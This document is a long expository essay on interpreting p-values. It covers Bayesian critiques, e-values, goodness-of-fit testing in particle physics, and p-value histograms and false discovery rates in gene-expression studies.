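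But the interval has to be narrow compared with the standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Berger and Delampady calculated that when p is 0.05, replacing an interval by a point changes the p-value by at most 10% if the interval extends no more than about 0.22 standard errors on each side. That limit is 0.022σ with 100 measurements but only 0.0022σ with 10,000. A belief that vitamin C has "almost no effect" may justify a lump in a small trial but not in a very large one.

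### Do p-values overstate the evidence?

Berger and Sellke concluded that p-values can be "highly misleading measures of the evidence" against a point hypothesis. Many critics have since restated this as the claim that p-values overstate the evidence.

In *The "P-values overstate the evidence against the null" fallacy*, Mayo rejects the claim. She thinks a conflict between a p-value and a posterior probability counts against the posterior probability, because the lump is the questionable part. She also objects to Berger and Sellke's defense of a prior of one half. They ask who would be convinced by an analyst who gave a hypothesis a prior probability of 0.1 and then rejected it because its posterior probability was 0.05. Mayo finds it curious to make a hypothesis harder to reject so that a rejection will look more impressive. She quotes Greenland and Charles Poole, who say that a lump of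 one half amounts to an even bet that decisive proof of the hypothesis already exists.

The statistician Stephen Senn, whom Mayo also quotes, points out that Bayesians with different priors disagree sharply with one another, so it is no surprise that p-values disagree with some of them. He compares the critics to someone who switches from dosing children by age to dosing them by weight but keeps the old number, so that the dose for a child of a given age in years goes to a child weighing that many kilograms. In the same way, 0.05 may be a sensible threshold for a p-value but not for a posterior probability.

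Gelman thinks that both the lump at zero and the wide spread in the usual prior are often unrealistic, because effects in fields such as epidemiology and political science are rarely exactly zero and rarely huge. His objection to the wide spread also applies to the agreement between p-values and posterior probabilities for one-sided hypotheses, which depends on a very wide prior. In one example, a survey suggested that attractive parents have more daughters, with a two-sided p-value of 0.2 after correction. A flat prior gives a 90% probability that the effect is positive, but Gelman thinks a probability of about 60% is more plausible, because known influences on the sex ratio are tiny. That leaves a probability of about 40% that the effect is not positive, much higher than the one-sided p-value of 0.1, even though the prior has no lump at zero.

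These replies show that no single correction will turn p-values into posterior probabilities, but not that p = 0.05 is strong evidence. Without any prior, we can compare zero with the value of μ that fits the data best. When t is 1.96, the data are e^(t²/2) = 6.8 times as probable under the best-fitting value as under zero, and every other value of μ gives a smaller ratio. This is far below the 19 to 1 that people often read into p = 0.05. Michael Lew, commenting on Mayo's post, says that critics should compare p-values with likelihoods, not posterior probabilities. Mayo would still object to treating a likelihood ratio as the standard, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to regard p = 0.05 as modest evidence, whatever they think of lumps of prior probability.

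### When the prior makes the data nearly impossible

Bickel (2021), in *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Defended and Calibrated by Bayesian Model Checking*, defends p-values by checking the Bayesian model behind the posterior probability. If a hypothesis has a high posterior probability despite a tiny p-value, such a small p-value may have been very improbable under the model. A prior predictive check would then reject the model, including its priors.

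The argument uses Bayes' theorem. Let H be the hypothesis, P the p-value that the experiment will produce, and p the value observed. If H is true, P is at or below p with probability p, so

P(H | P ≤ p) = p × P(H) / P(P ≤ p)

For the left-hand side to be large when p is small, the denominator must also be small. The denominator is the probability, averaged over the whole Bayesian model, of a p-value at least as small as the one observed. Suppose the analyst discards any model for which it is at or below a threshold γ. Every model that survives then satisfies

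P(H | P ≤ p) < p × P(H) / γ

For example, when a coin landed heads 15 times in 20 tosses and the only rival to a fair coin had a 0.25 chance of heads, the posterior probability of "fair" was 0.9998. But with equal priors, that pair of models gives 15 or more heads only about 1% of the time, so it would fail a check with γ = 0.05.

Bickel applies the bound to the discovery of the Higgs boson, where the p-value was about 0.0000005. With a prior probability of 10/11 for "no Higgs boson" and γ = 0.005, the posterior probability is below about 0.0001. The bound is much less useful for ordinary results. If p and γ are both 0.05, it shows only that the posterior probability is below the prior.

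A more serious limitation is that the bound applies to the posterior probability given only that the p-value was p or less, not given the exact data. In Lindley's paradox with 10,000 measurements, the model produces a p-value of 0.05 or less about 52% of the time, because almost any nonzero μ would give one, so the model easily passes the check. The posterior probability that μ is zero is 0.048 given only that p is at most 0.05, but 0.94 given the exact average.

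Bickel appears to overlook this difference in an example about extrasensory perception. An experiment had 52,263,471 successes in 104,490,000 trials, where half were expected, which gives a p-value of 0.0003. One Bayesian analysis gave "no effect" a posterior probability above 0.95. Bickel says this model would fail his check because his bound is 0.03, but the 0.95 was based on the exact number of successes. If the chance of success under the alternative is uniform from 0 to 1, the posterior probability of no effect is 0.92, and the model still passes because it produces p-values this small about half the time.

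Bickel defends using the less specific information when reliable priors are unavailable, because the posterior probability given the exact p-value usually has no useful upper limit. His check works best against models in which neither hypothesis makes a small p-value likely. An analyst would need a different check to detect the problem in Lindley's paradox, one that looks for averages too far from zero for the point hypothesis but much too close to zero for the alternative.

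### E-values

E-values, which average at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, measure the evidence against that hypothesis without giving it a prior probability. Chugg and colleagues explain that the Bayes factor against a point hypothesis is an e-value. If the data have density f₀ under the hypothesis and f₁ under the alternative, the average of f₁/f₀ when the hypothesis is true is

∫ [f₁(x)/f₀(x)] f₀(x) dx = ∫ f₁(x) dx = 1

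A nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20. The reciprocal of an e-value is therefore a valid p-value, though usually a conservative one. *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) cites a stronger result, that this p-value remains valid even if the analyst chooses the significance level after seeing the data. Ordinary p-values don't have this property.

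Converting a p-value to an e-value requires a function called a calibrator. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* (2026) defines it as a function that never rises as p increases and whose graph has an area of at most 1 under it. The function κp^(κ−1) qualifies if the analyst fixes κ in advance. With κ = 1/2, a p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and 0.01 becomes 5. An e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006.

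The 2001 bound gives somewhat larger numbers, 2.5 for p = 0.05 and 8 for p = 0.01, because it uses whichever κ gives the largest value for the observed p. These numbers are not e-values, since their average is infinite when the tested hypothesis is true. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) points out that no single calibrator is best for all p-values. For example, κ = 0.1 turns a p-value of 0.05 into only 1.5, but it turns a p-value of one in a million into about 25,000, compared with 500 for κ = 1/2. *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration* deals with this in a series of tests by using the earlier results to choose each new test's calibrator before its p-value is known.

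Converted e-values are usually weaker than those designed for a particular problem. The usual thresholds are also cautious, because they rely only on the average being at most 1. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) instead generates reference e-values under the hypothesis and finds where the observed e-value ranks among them. This gives an exact error rate, but the rank is itself a kind of p-value.

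E-values support the view that p = 0.05 is weak evidence, and they come with a guarantee about long-run errors that frequentists can accept. But they don't resolve Lindley's paradox. With 10,000 measurements and p = 0.05, the Bayes factor against zero, which is an e-value, is 0.07. Chugg and colleagues warn that a small e-value is not generally evidence for the hypothesis being tested, because an e-value is like the payoff from a bet, and the bet may have been a bad one. Here the bet was on a large effect, and a bet on a small one would have paid more.

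### What would settle the question in a given field

The disagreement is partly empirical. Berger and Sellke imagine an astronomer who looks back at old tests of point hypotheses, about half of which turned out to be true. The astronomer picks out the tests in which t was between 1.96 and 2. A true hypothesis gives such a result 0.44% of the time, and a false one at most 1.6% of the time. At least 22% of the hypotheses in this group should therefore be true, even though their p-values were all just below 0.05.

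Researchers in a real field could make the same count using large follow-up studies, and frequentists could accept the result because it is a frequency. The result would depend on how often the hypotheses tested in that field are true, how large the real effects are and how large the original studies were. It might be well above 22% in a field where researchers test many unlikely ideas with small samples, and well below 22% where they mostly test promising treatments. The count would have to include unpublished studies, and the follow-up studies would have to be precise enough to distinguish a negligible effect from a useful one.

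If nobody in the field believes that effects are ever exactly zero, researchers could count how often an effect turned out to have the opposite sign or to be too small to matter. But some questions, such as whether neutrinos are their own antiparticles, have no comparable past cases to count, so physicists will have to argue about the prior or collect enough data to make it unimportant.

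## What a small or an unremarkable p-value says about one model

Physicists often have to judge a model although nobody has agreed on a prior or listed the possible rivals. Beaujean and colleagues offer working rules for this situation:

- A good model gives p-values with a roughly flat distribution between 0 and 1.
- A bad model usually gives p-values that pile up near 0.
- A small p-value is worrying. If someone could reasonably build another model with a higher p-value, the present one is probably a poor choice.
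- If the p-value is not too small, the model is adequate for the existing data.

Calling a model adequate is a weak claim, because several models that contradict one another can all be adequate for the same data. Beaujean and colleagues recommend keeping every model that gives a reasonable p-value, and they expect scientists to choose among these models on other grounds, such as simplicity.

The rules don't define "too small", but three of the four authors had named a figure a few years earlier. *BAT* (Caldwell, Kollár and Kröninger, 2008), which describes their software for Bayesian data analysis, counts a p-value above about 0.1 as a good fit and suggests choosing the simplest model that achieves one. A true model's p-value falls below 0.1 in 10% of cases, so the threshold can only be a rough guide.

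### The Bayesian argument for the rules

Beaujean and colleagues consider their rules essentially Bayesian. Their argument uses the density c·e^(−cp), their rough description of a bad model's p-values. With one bad rival and equal priors, Bayes' theorem gives

P(good | p) = 1 / (1 + c·e^(−cp))

The bad model gets a p-value below 0.05 in 39% of experiments if c is 10, in 99% if c is 100, and in only 9% if c is 1.5. For a c as low as 1.5, we divide the density by 1 − e^(−c) so that its total area is 1. The last column of the table replaces the exponential curve with a specific case, a one-sided test on a Gaussian measurement whose true value is two standard errors above the model's prediction.

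| p-value | Posterior if c = 1.5 | Posterior if c = 10 | Posterior if c = 100 | Posterior if the truth is 2 standard errors away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.42 | above 0.999 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.94 | above 0.999 | 0.88 |

The column for c = 10 agrees well with the rules. A small p-value makes the model improbable, and a p-value of 0.5 makes it probable. But a p-value counts against the model only if it is below ln(c)/c, which is 0.23 for c = 10 and 0.046 for c = 100. No single cutoff works for both values of c, because a p-value of 0.2 counts slightly against the model when c = 10 and overwhelmingly for it when c = 100.

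The posterior has a lower limit of 1/(1 + c), or 0.09 when c is 10, only because the exponential curve levels off at a height of c as p approaches zero. The density in the last column keeps rising, so a p-value of 0.00001 would reduce the posterior there to 0.0015. The exponential formula therefore understates the evidence in very small p-values, at least when the rival predicts such values far more often than the model does.

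The column for c = 1.5 is a more serious problem for the fourth rule. The posterior stays between 0.34 and 0.70 whatever the p-value, and p = 0.5 leaves it at 0.52. Beaujean and colleagues assume that c is much greater than 1, which means that a bad model would usually have produced a small p-value. An unremarkable p-value supports a model only if c is that large, and the p-value can't show whether it is.

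They also conclude that the posterior approaches 1 when p is large enough. This holds only if every rival is bad. Suppose we add a third model whose data would also give the first model a flat distribution of p-values, and give each of the three a prior of one third. With c = 10 for the bad rival and p = 0.5, the first model's posterior is 0.48 instead of 0.94.

### Four curves and 10,000 data sets

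Beaujean and colleagues tested their rules on a common problem in physics, a narrow peak on top of a rising background. The true curve in their simulation was

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.02x² + a Gaussian peak at x = 5

with x running from 0 to 20. The peak was about 12 units high and had a standard deviation of 0.5. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 and generated 10,000 data sets with 25 evenly spaced points and 10,000 more with 100 points. Then they fitted four curves to each data set and calculated chi-square p-values.

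| Fitted curve | p-values with 25 points | p-values with 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic background, no peak | Piled up near 0 | Usually very small |
| Constant background and a peak | Piled up near 0 | Usually very small |
| Straight-line background and a peak | Roughly flat | Falling, but often large |
| Quadratic background and a peak (correct) | Roughly flat | Roughly flat |

The rules work for the first two curves. The third curve is wrong, but with 25 data points its p-values look like those of the correct curve. Beaujean and colleagues still found it hard to exclude with 100 points.

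A rough calculation shows why. Their fit required the line to be at or above zero at x = 0. The best line that meets this constraint stays within 2 units of the true background, which is half an error bar. With 100 points, this misfit adds about 5 to a chi-square that would otherwise be around 95, give or take 14. The wrong curve should therefore get a p-value below 0.05 in only about one data set in ten.

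That is close to the figure for c = 1.5. If the only choices are a straight and a quadratic background, with equal priors, and the straight one gets a p-value of 0.5, its posterior probability is still only about one half. This may not matter for measuring the peak, because either background will do, but it leaves open whether the background curves upward.

### Choosing the discrepancy variable

The choice of R determines which faults a test can detect. Beaujean and colleagues repeated the simulation with their variable for runs of points on one side of the curve, calculated separately for runs above and below it. With 100 points, the test based on runs above the curve detected the faults in the first two models more often than chi-square did, because a missing peak leaves several neighboring points too high. For the straight-line background, runs above the curve did about as well as chi-square,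 while runs below it gave a rather flat distribution of p-values.

An unsuitable R can make a test worthless. In another example, Beaujean and colleagues simulated decay times between 0 and 20 in which later times were more common, and fitted an exponential decay law, under which later times are less common. They used the likelihood itself as the discrepancy variable, with a lower likelihood counting as a worse fit. For N decay times t₁ to t_N and a mean lifetime τ, the likelihood is

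τ^(−N) × e^(−Σtᵢ/τ)

The best-fitting τ is the average of the observed times. With τ fixed at that value, the likelihood depends on the data only through the sum of the times, and a larger sum gives a lower likelihood. So the p-value is the chance that N times from an exponential distribution whose mean is the observed average will add up to more than the observed sum. Whatever the times were, that chance is a little under one half, at 0.46 for 10 decays and 0.487 for 100.

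When they instead counted the decays in intervals one unit wide and used Pearson's chi-square, the p-value was zero to the precision of their calculation. Unlike the sum of the times, the counts show how many decays occurred early and late. An ordinary chi-square for a fitted curve also comes from a likelihood, but it avoids this problem because each measured height belongs to a particular x.

Heinrich, in *Pitfalls of Goodness-of-Fit from Likelihood*, had already warned particle physicists about this method, which several of their textbooks recommended. He thought people kept using it partly because its p-values looked reasonable, since values near 0 or 1 would have made them investigate.

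The method still fails when the lifetime is fixed in advance. Suppose the model is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the real data come from a triangular distribution between 0 and 2, which also has a mean of 1. Heinrich points out that the triangular data are more likely to pass the test than exponential data, because their average varies less. For example, a rule that rejects averages more than 0.196 away from 1 would reject about 5% of exponential samples of 100, but only about two triangular samples in a million. Heinrich also shows that the result changes if we analyze the square root of each time instead of the time itself, although the data contain the same information.

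The method confuses two comparisons that *A Paradox about Likelihood Ratios?* (2017) distinguishes. Fitting compares parameter values for the same data, whereas a goodness-of-fit test compares data sets for the same parameter value. A parameter value can fit the data better than any other even if the model would almost never produce those data.

Two discrepancy variables can rank the same models differently, as a case from astronomy shows. In 2010 a team of astronomers reported six planets around the star GJ 581, where others had found four. Their main argument was that reduced chi-square, which is chi-square divided by the degrees of freedom, fell from 3.46 with four planets to 2.51 with six. Using the same 241 measurements, Andrae, Schulze-Hartung and Melchior (2010), in *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared*, divided each miss by its error bar. If a model is right, these scaled misses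 should follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The p-value from testing this was 0.00013 with four planets and 0.00000007 with six.

Andrae and colleagues concluded that this test strongly favored four planets over six. Comparing two p-values is a poor basis for that conclusion, because p-values don't measure support. Their other conclusion, that neither model fits, is safer. Perhaps the models fail because both assume circular orbits when the real ones are elliptical. If the error bars were right, a reduced chi-square of 2.51 with more than 200 measurements already showed that the six-planet model was inadequate.

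### Fitted parameters

A curve fitted to data will lie closer to them than the true curve does, so its p-value will be too high unless the calculation allows for the fitting. For chi-square, the usual correction is to subtract the number of fitted parameters from the number of data points. *chi^2 and Linear Fits* gives the example of 58 points and 8 parameters, for which chi-square should be 50, give or take 10.

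The correction for fitted parameters can matter a great deal in small data sets. With 25 points and six fitted parameters, a correct model typically has a chi-square of about 19. The p-value is then 0.46 with 19 degrees of freedom, but 0.80 if the analyst forgets the correction and uses 25. With 1,000 points and six parameters, forgetting it only changes a typical p-value from 0.49 to 0.55.

Beaujean and colleagues list the conditions under which the N − n correction is exact:

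- The noise is Gaussian and its size doesn't depend on the parameters.
- The curve is a linear function of the parameters, as in a + bx + cx².
- The fit has found the lowest possible chi-square.

Andrae and colleagues add that the parameters must have different effects on the curve. If the curve has the form a + b, where both are constants, only their sum affects the curve, so fitting it removes one degree of freedom instead of two. Limits on parameter values also matter. A straight line can normally pass through any two points, but not if the analyst has ruled out negative slopes and the second point is lower than the first.

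The N − n formula for degrees of freedom can fail badly for curves that are not linear in their parameters. Andrae and colleagues give the example of A·cos(Bx + C), which has three parameters. If B can be as large as we like, the curve can oscillate fast enough to pass through any number of points, provided no two have the same x. Chi-square is then always zero, and the formula would give a p-value of 1 for every data set, even though the fit has no degrees of freedom left.

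They conclude that nobody should use reduced chi-square for nonlinear models, which is too strict as a practical rule. The correct model in Beaujean and colleagues' simulation is nonlinear, because its peak has an adjustable position and width, yet its p-values were roughly flat with the N − n correction. Nobody could have known this without the simulation, so an analyst with a nonlinear model should simulate data from it, fit each simulated data set in the same way as the real one, and see how chi-square varies.

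Even for linear models, reduced chi-square is a poor summary on its own. A value of 1.3 gives a p-value of 0.14 with 25 degrees of freedom but less than one in a billion with 1,000. Cowan and Lista therefore advise physicists who report reduced chi-square to give the degrees of freedom as well.

### Small counts

When the data are counts of events in bins, there are several versions of chi-square. Let mᵢ be the number of events in bin i and λᵢ the number the model predicts. Pearson's version divides by the predicted count and Neyman's by the observed count:

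Pearson: Σ (mᵢ − λᵢ)² / λᵢ

Neyman: Σ (mᵢ − λᵢ)² / mᵢ

Pearson's and Neyman's totals are nearly the same for large counts but not for small ones. If a model predicts 4 events in a bin and 1 occurs, the bin adds 2.25 to Pearson's total and 9 to Neyman's. If 7 occur, it adds 2.25 to Pearson's and 1.3 to Neyman's. An empty bin makes Neyman's total infinite. Some analysts replace the zero with 1. Others leave the bin out, which Beaujean and colleagues say can be very misleading because an empty bin is valuable information.

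They repeated their simulation with counts in 25 bins. Outside the peak, the true curve predicted between about 0.2 and 18 events per bin. Neyman's version gave far too many p-values near zero, even when they tested the true curve with its true parameters. Pearson's version gave a reasonably flat distribution of p-values for good models.

Physicists disagree somewhat about a third version, the likelihood ratio:

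2 Σ [λᵢ − mᵢ + mᵢ ln(mᵢ/λᵢ)]

Beaujean and colleagues found that the likelihood ratio statistic gave good models too many low p-values, and they preferred Pearson's statistic. Cowan and Lista generally expect the likelihood ratio to be more accurate, because its distribution approaches the chi-square distribution faster as the counts grow. *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Projections for Beyond the Standard Model Physics* (2026) supports them with an example in which the likelihood ratio's p-value was close to the exact one and Pearson's was noticeably lower.

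Both findings make sense for a single bin with a predicted count of 1. A proper chi-square term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Pearson's term has the right mean but a variance of 3, so extremely large totals, and therefore extremely small p-values, are too common. The likelihood-ratio term has a mean of 1.15. Over 25 such bins, this adds almost 4 to the total, which lowers even typical p-values. Neither formula is reliable for all small counts, but a computer can now simulate the exact distribution of either one.

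Beaujean and colleagues also used the probability of all the binned counts as a discrepancy variable and simulated its distribution. The p-values were flat for the true curve with its true parameters. To allow for n fitted parameters, they found the chi-square value that would give the same p-value with N degrees of freedom, where N is the number of bins, and then recalculated the p-value with N − n. For 25 bins and six parameters, this changes a p-value of 0.80 to 0.46. They had no proof that this correction would work for counts, but it made the correct model's p-values nearly flat.

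### Fits that stop too early

A computer usually searches for the best parameters by starting with a guess and adjusting it until chi-square stops falling. The search may stop at a local minimum far from the lowest one, which leaves chi-square too high. A good model can then get a small p-value because the software didn't find its best parameters.

This happened in Beaujean and colleagues' first attempt at their simulation. They started a standard fitting program in the middle of each parameter's allowed range, and got too many small p-values for the two curves whose p-value distributions should have been flat. The distributions depended on the allowed ranges because the program missed the best solution more often when the ranges were wider. When they first explored the parameter values at random and then started the program from the best point found, the distributions became much flatter.

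### Wrong error bars and p-values near 1

Error bars that are too small inflate chi-square and lower the p-value. Cowan and Lista point out that they also make the stated uncertainties of the fitted parameters too small, because the same error bars determine those uncertainties. A poor fit can therefore have misleadingly small uncertainties, though people sometimes expect large ones.

Error bars that are too large push the p-value toward 1. If all of them are 25% too large, chi-square is only 64% of what it should be. With 25 points and no fitted parameters, a typical chi-square falls from 25 to 16 and the p-value is about 0.91, which few people would notice. With 100 points, a typical chi-square falls from 100 to 64 and the p-value is about 0.998.

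A true model gives a p-value above 0.998 only once in 500 experiments, as often as one below 0.002. It is therefore misleading to read p-values very close to 1 as Caldwell and colleagues did in 2008, when they wrote that, among several models, the one with the largest p-value represents the data best. *A quasi-Bayesian goodness of fit test*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes for astronomers, treats both extremes as warnings and says that a chi-square far below the number of degrees of freedom usually means that someone has overestimated the errors.

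Another possible cause is that the experimenter included a shared calibration error in every error bar as though it were independent for each point. This error moves all the points together, so it adds little to their scatter around a fitted curve that can move with them. The curve may also be too flexible, like the cosine with no limit on B.

The model itself can be badly wrong too. The lecture notes give an example of stars whose velocities along our line of sight have a standard deviation of 8 kilometers per second, and a model that sets it to 10,000. If R depends on the likelihood, the real data fit this model better than any simulated data do, because every real velocity is close to zero, where the model's density is highest, while the simulated velocities are spread over tens of thousands of kilometers per second. A plot of the real and simulated velocities would show the mistake immediately.

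A high p-value is no cause for concern if the method tends to produce high values. For example, the formula for the p-values for runs makes no allowance for fitted parameters, so Beaujean and colleagues expect these p-values to be rather large for good models. Judging a high p-value therefore requires knowing how unusual it would be for data generated by the model and fitted in the same way.

### What particle physicists do now

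Cowan and Lista explain that a goodness-of-fit test has no particular alternative in view, so it will generally be less powerful against any given alternative than a test designed for it. They suggest using several tests that are sensitive to different faults. *Combine*, the main statistical software of the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, offers three. *The CMS statistical analysis and combination tool* (2024) describes them:

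- The saturated test compares the likelihood of the fitted model with that of a model that has a free parameter for every bin and so reproduces the data exactly.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the model.
- The Anderson–Darling test combines the gaps along the whole distribution and gives more weight to its tails.

*Accelerating Discovery* (2026) shows that the saturated test is the same as chi-square for Gaussian data. The software finds the distribution of each variable by simulation instead of with a formula. In the CMS example, 10,000 simulated data sets gave a p-value of 0.73.

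Simulations can also account for uncertain features of the experiment. *Measurement of reconstructed final-state kinematics in charged-current interactions on water* (2026), from a neutrino experiment in Japan, calculates the p-value this way. For each simulated experiment, the physicists drew new values for the uncertain quantities, such as those describing the beam and detector, and generated data from those values. The p-value was the share of simulated experiments whose best fit was worse than that of the real data.

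Some physicists still use simpler rules. *A Likelihood Ratio Framework for Highly Motivated Subdominant Signals* (2025) suggests rejecting a model if chi-square is more than three standard deviations above its expected value. Because chi-square has a long upper tail, this rule is less strict than the same cutoff would be for a normal distribution. The cutoff corresponds to a p-value of about 0.013 with 5 degrees of freedom, 0.007 with 20 and 0.002 with 1,000.

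An unremarkable p-value can also do little to separate rival models. The Belle II experiment in Japan studies a rare decay in which a B meson turns into a kaon and something the detector can't record. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, the missing part is a pair of neutrinos. *Constraints on invisible B⁺→K⁺X decays from the Belle II B⁺→K⁺νν̄ measurement* (2026) considers an unknown particle instead. The p-values were 0.83 and 0.82 for two versions of the new particle and 0.58 for an unconstrained version of the Standard Model. All three fit well, and the higher values are not a reason to believe in the particle. The paper compares the models separately, using Bayes factors.

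T2K in Japan and NOvA in the United States measure how neutrinos change from one type to another over hundreds of kilometers. In *Joint neutrino oscillation analysis from the T2K and NOvA experiments* (2025), the two teams required a posterior predictive p-value above 0.05 for their combined data, and got 0.75. They also checked each sample separately, correcting for the number of samples. Physicists do not yet know whether a particular one of the three neutrino masses is larger or smaller than the other two. The p-value was 0.73 assuming it is larger and 0.76 assuming it is smaller, so both models are adequate for the data even though only one can be true.

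Posterior predictive p-values tend to stay near 0.5, so 0.05 is a lenient requirement. The teams also simulated data using different assumptions about how neutrinos interact with atomic nuclei, and analyzed those data with their usual model. They required the uncertainty ranges for the main results to change in width by no more than 10%, and the centers of those ranges to move by no more than half the systematic uncertainty. The model met these requirements in every case. This kind of test is closer to what a physicist needs to know, because a model with a small fault can still give the right answer to the physicist's question.

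### How to read a single p-value

An analyst with many similar data sets could look at the distribution of their p-values. The following procedure is reasonable when there is only one p-value.

1. Find out what the test could have detected. Simulate data with a fault that would change the conclusions, such as a curved background or a missing peak, and count how often the p-value is small. If this rarely happens, choose a different R or collect more data.
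2. Check how p-values behave when the model is true. Simulate data from the fitted model, refit every simulated data set, and compare the real R with the results. This matters most for small counts and nonlinear curves.
3. If p is small, check the simplest explanations first. Start the fit from several different points, review the error bars, and ask how many other tests the analyst tried. If the p-value is still small, plot the differences between data and model to see where the fit fails, and try to build a model that does better there. A single p-value of 0.04 is a reason to do this work, not to abandon a model that has succeeded elsewhere.
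4. If p is unremarkable, go on using the model for purposes that the first step covered. Keep any rivals that also fit, and compare them with a Bayes factor or an experiment for which they make different predictions.
5. If p is very close to 1, check for error bars that are too large, errors that the points share, and a curve with too much freedom. Then plot the data beside a few simulated data sets.

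## What a collection of p-values can show

A laboratory that compares gene activity in two kinds of tissue gets thousands of p-values, one for each gene. Such a collection can expose faults in the tests. Unlike a single p-value, it also lets analysts estimate, under some assumptions, how often the tested hypotheses are true and how the p-values are distributed when the hypotheses are false.

The hypothesis under test is usually that a gene is equally active in both tissues. Statisticians call this the null hypothesis, and they call a gene or test "null" when the hypothesis is true for it.

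### Reading a histogram of p-values

A good first step is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bins and count the p-values in each. Exact p-values from null tests have a flat distribution, so each bin should receive about 5% of them. Real effects usually add p-values near 0. *p-Value Histograms* (Breheny, Stromberg and Lambert, 2018) therefore calls a histogram regular if it is flat or slopes downward; any other shape suggests a problem.

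| Shape | Usual causes |
|---|---|
| Flat | No real effects, or effects too small for the tests to detect |
| Flat with a peak near 0 | Some real effects, or noise that the analyst has underestimated |
| Piled up near 1 | Overcautious tests, such as many tests on small counts; one-sided tests in the wrong direction |
| Peaks at both ends | One-sided tests when real effects go in both directions; real effects mixed with very small counts |
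| Hump in the middle | Correlated tests, or a wrong formula for the distribution of the discrepancy variable |

In one experiment that Breheny and colleagues examined, 27 of 201 mouse genes had p-values below 0.05. If the treatment affected none of the genes and the tests were independent, we would expect about 10 such p-values, and the chance of getting more than 15 would be at most 5%. So some genes probably responded to the treatment, although no single gene was significant after correction for the number of tests.

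Correlated genes complicate this reasoning because genes that rise and fall together get similar p-values, producing a bump wherever those p-values lie. Breheny and colleagues found a spike near 0.9 in an experiment on 536 highly correlated genes. They shuffled the samples among the treatment groups 1,000 times, keeping all the measurements from each sample together. This removes any real effect but preserves the correlations. Such spikes were not unusual in the shuffled data.

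A hump can also come from a bad approximation. *General Behaviour of P-Values Under the Null and Alternative* (2020) shows a histogram of over 13 million p-values from a genetic study of lung cancer, with a second hump far from 0. The paper's simpler examples produce similar humps when the analyst uses the wrong variance or a normal approximation that doesn't fit.

Irregular p-value histograms are common. Päll, Luidalepp and colleagues (2023), in *A field-wide assessment of differential expression profiling by high-throughput sequencing*, classified histograms from 4,616 studies of gene activity. Only 25% had the expected shape, flat with a peak near 0. Another 26% had peaks at both ends, 9.5% piled up near 1, and 39% had other irregular shapes. Seventeen histograms were flat throughout. The share with the expected shape ranged from almost none to about three quarters, depending on which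 program the researchers used. Removing genes with low counts doubled the overall share but didn't eliminate the differences between programs.

Sometimes the analyst knows in advance that every null hypothesis should be true. In a randomized trial, patients are assigned to groups at random, so p-values for differences between the groups in age or weight before treatment should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* discusses a proposal to use this to check whether researchers really randomized their patients. One objection is that measurements such as height and weight are correlated, so their p-values are too.

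### Why a flat histogram doesn't prove the models right

Suppose 10,000 treatments all have a real effect, so every null hypothesis is false, but each effect is only a tenth of a standard error. Each two-sided test then has a 5.1% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05, so about 511 p-values will be that low, compared with 500 if every null hypothesis were true. Chance alone typically moves this count by about 22, so the histogram of p-values will look flat. With 100 times as much data in each test, the effects would equal one standard error, and about 1,700 p-values would be below 0.05.

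Low power also spreads the p-values of real effects across the whole histogram. Breheny and colleagues simulated 10,000 genes, of which 20% had real differences. With four observations per group, they couldn't identify any of these genes reliably, and many had moderate or large p-values. With ten observations per group, they could identify 504 at a false discovery rate of 5%.

### Two groups of tests

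Suppose a share π₀ of the tests are null. Their p-values have a flat density of 1. The other tests have some density f₁(p), which is usually high near 0 and falls as p rises. The density of all the p-values together is

f(p) = π₀ + (1 − π₀) f₁(p)

This is the two-groups model, which Efron (2008) describes in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*.

Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, estimates π₀ from the right-hand side of the histogram, where few p-values should come from real effects. Choose a cutoff λ, such as 0.5. Out of m tests, π₀m are null, and a fraction 1 − λ of these should have p-values above λ. If we treat all the p-values above λ as null, then

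estimated π₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ)m)

For example, if 3,500 of 10,000 p-values are above 0.5, the estimate is 3,500 / 5,000, so about 70% of the tests are null.

This estimate tends to be too high because some real effects also give large p-values. Suppose 70% of the tests are null and every real effect is one standard error in size. About a third of the real effects will then have two-sided p-values above 0.5, and the estimate will be about 90%. Raising λ usually reduces this bias, but it leaves fewer p-values to count, which makes the estimate less stable.

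### False discoveries in the list and at its edge

Now suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 p-values are at most 0.01. The 7,000 null tests should produce about 70 of these, so about 7% of the 1,000 are false discoveries. This is the tail false discovery rate. For a threshold t, the formula is

tail rate = π₀t / (share of all p-values at or below t)

Suppose also that 30 of the p-values are between 0.009 and 0.010. The null tests should produce about 7 of them, so about 23% of these 30 are false discoveries. This is the local false discovery rate, and its formula is

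local rate = π₀ / f(p)

The two rates differ because the 7% is an average over the whole list, which includes many p-values much smaller than 0.009. Null p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, but those from real effects are concentrated near 0, so false discoveries make up a larger share of the results near 0.01. A researcher deciding whether to follow up all 1,000 results needs the 7%, but the 23% is more relevant to a single result with p = 0.0095. Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, accepts a suggestion to use the tail rate to choose a list and the local rate to distinguish among the results on it.

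In *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, Storey and Tibshirani (2003) applied this method to 3,170 genes in breast tumors from patients with BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutations. They estimated that 67% of the genes were null. They also gave each gene a q-value, the lowest tail rate of any list that includes it. The q-value was at most 0.05 for 160 genes, so about 8 of these should be false discoveries. The gene MSH2 had a q-value of 0.013, but they warn that its probability of being a false discovery may be substantially higher, because the q-value is an average that includes genes with even smaller p-values.

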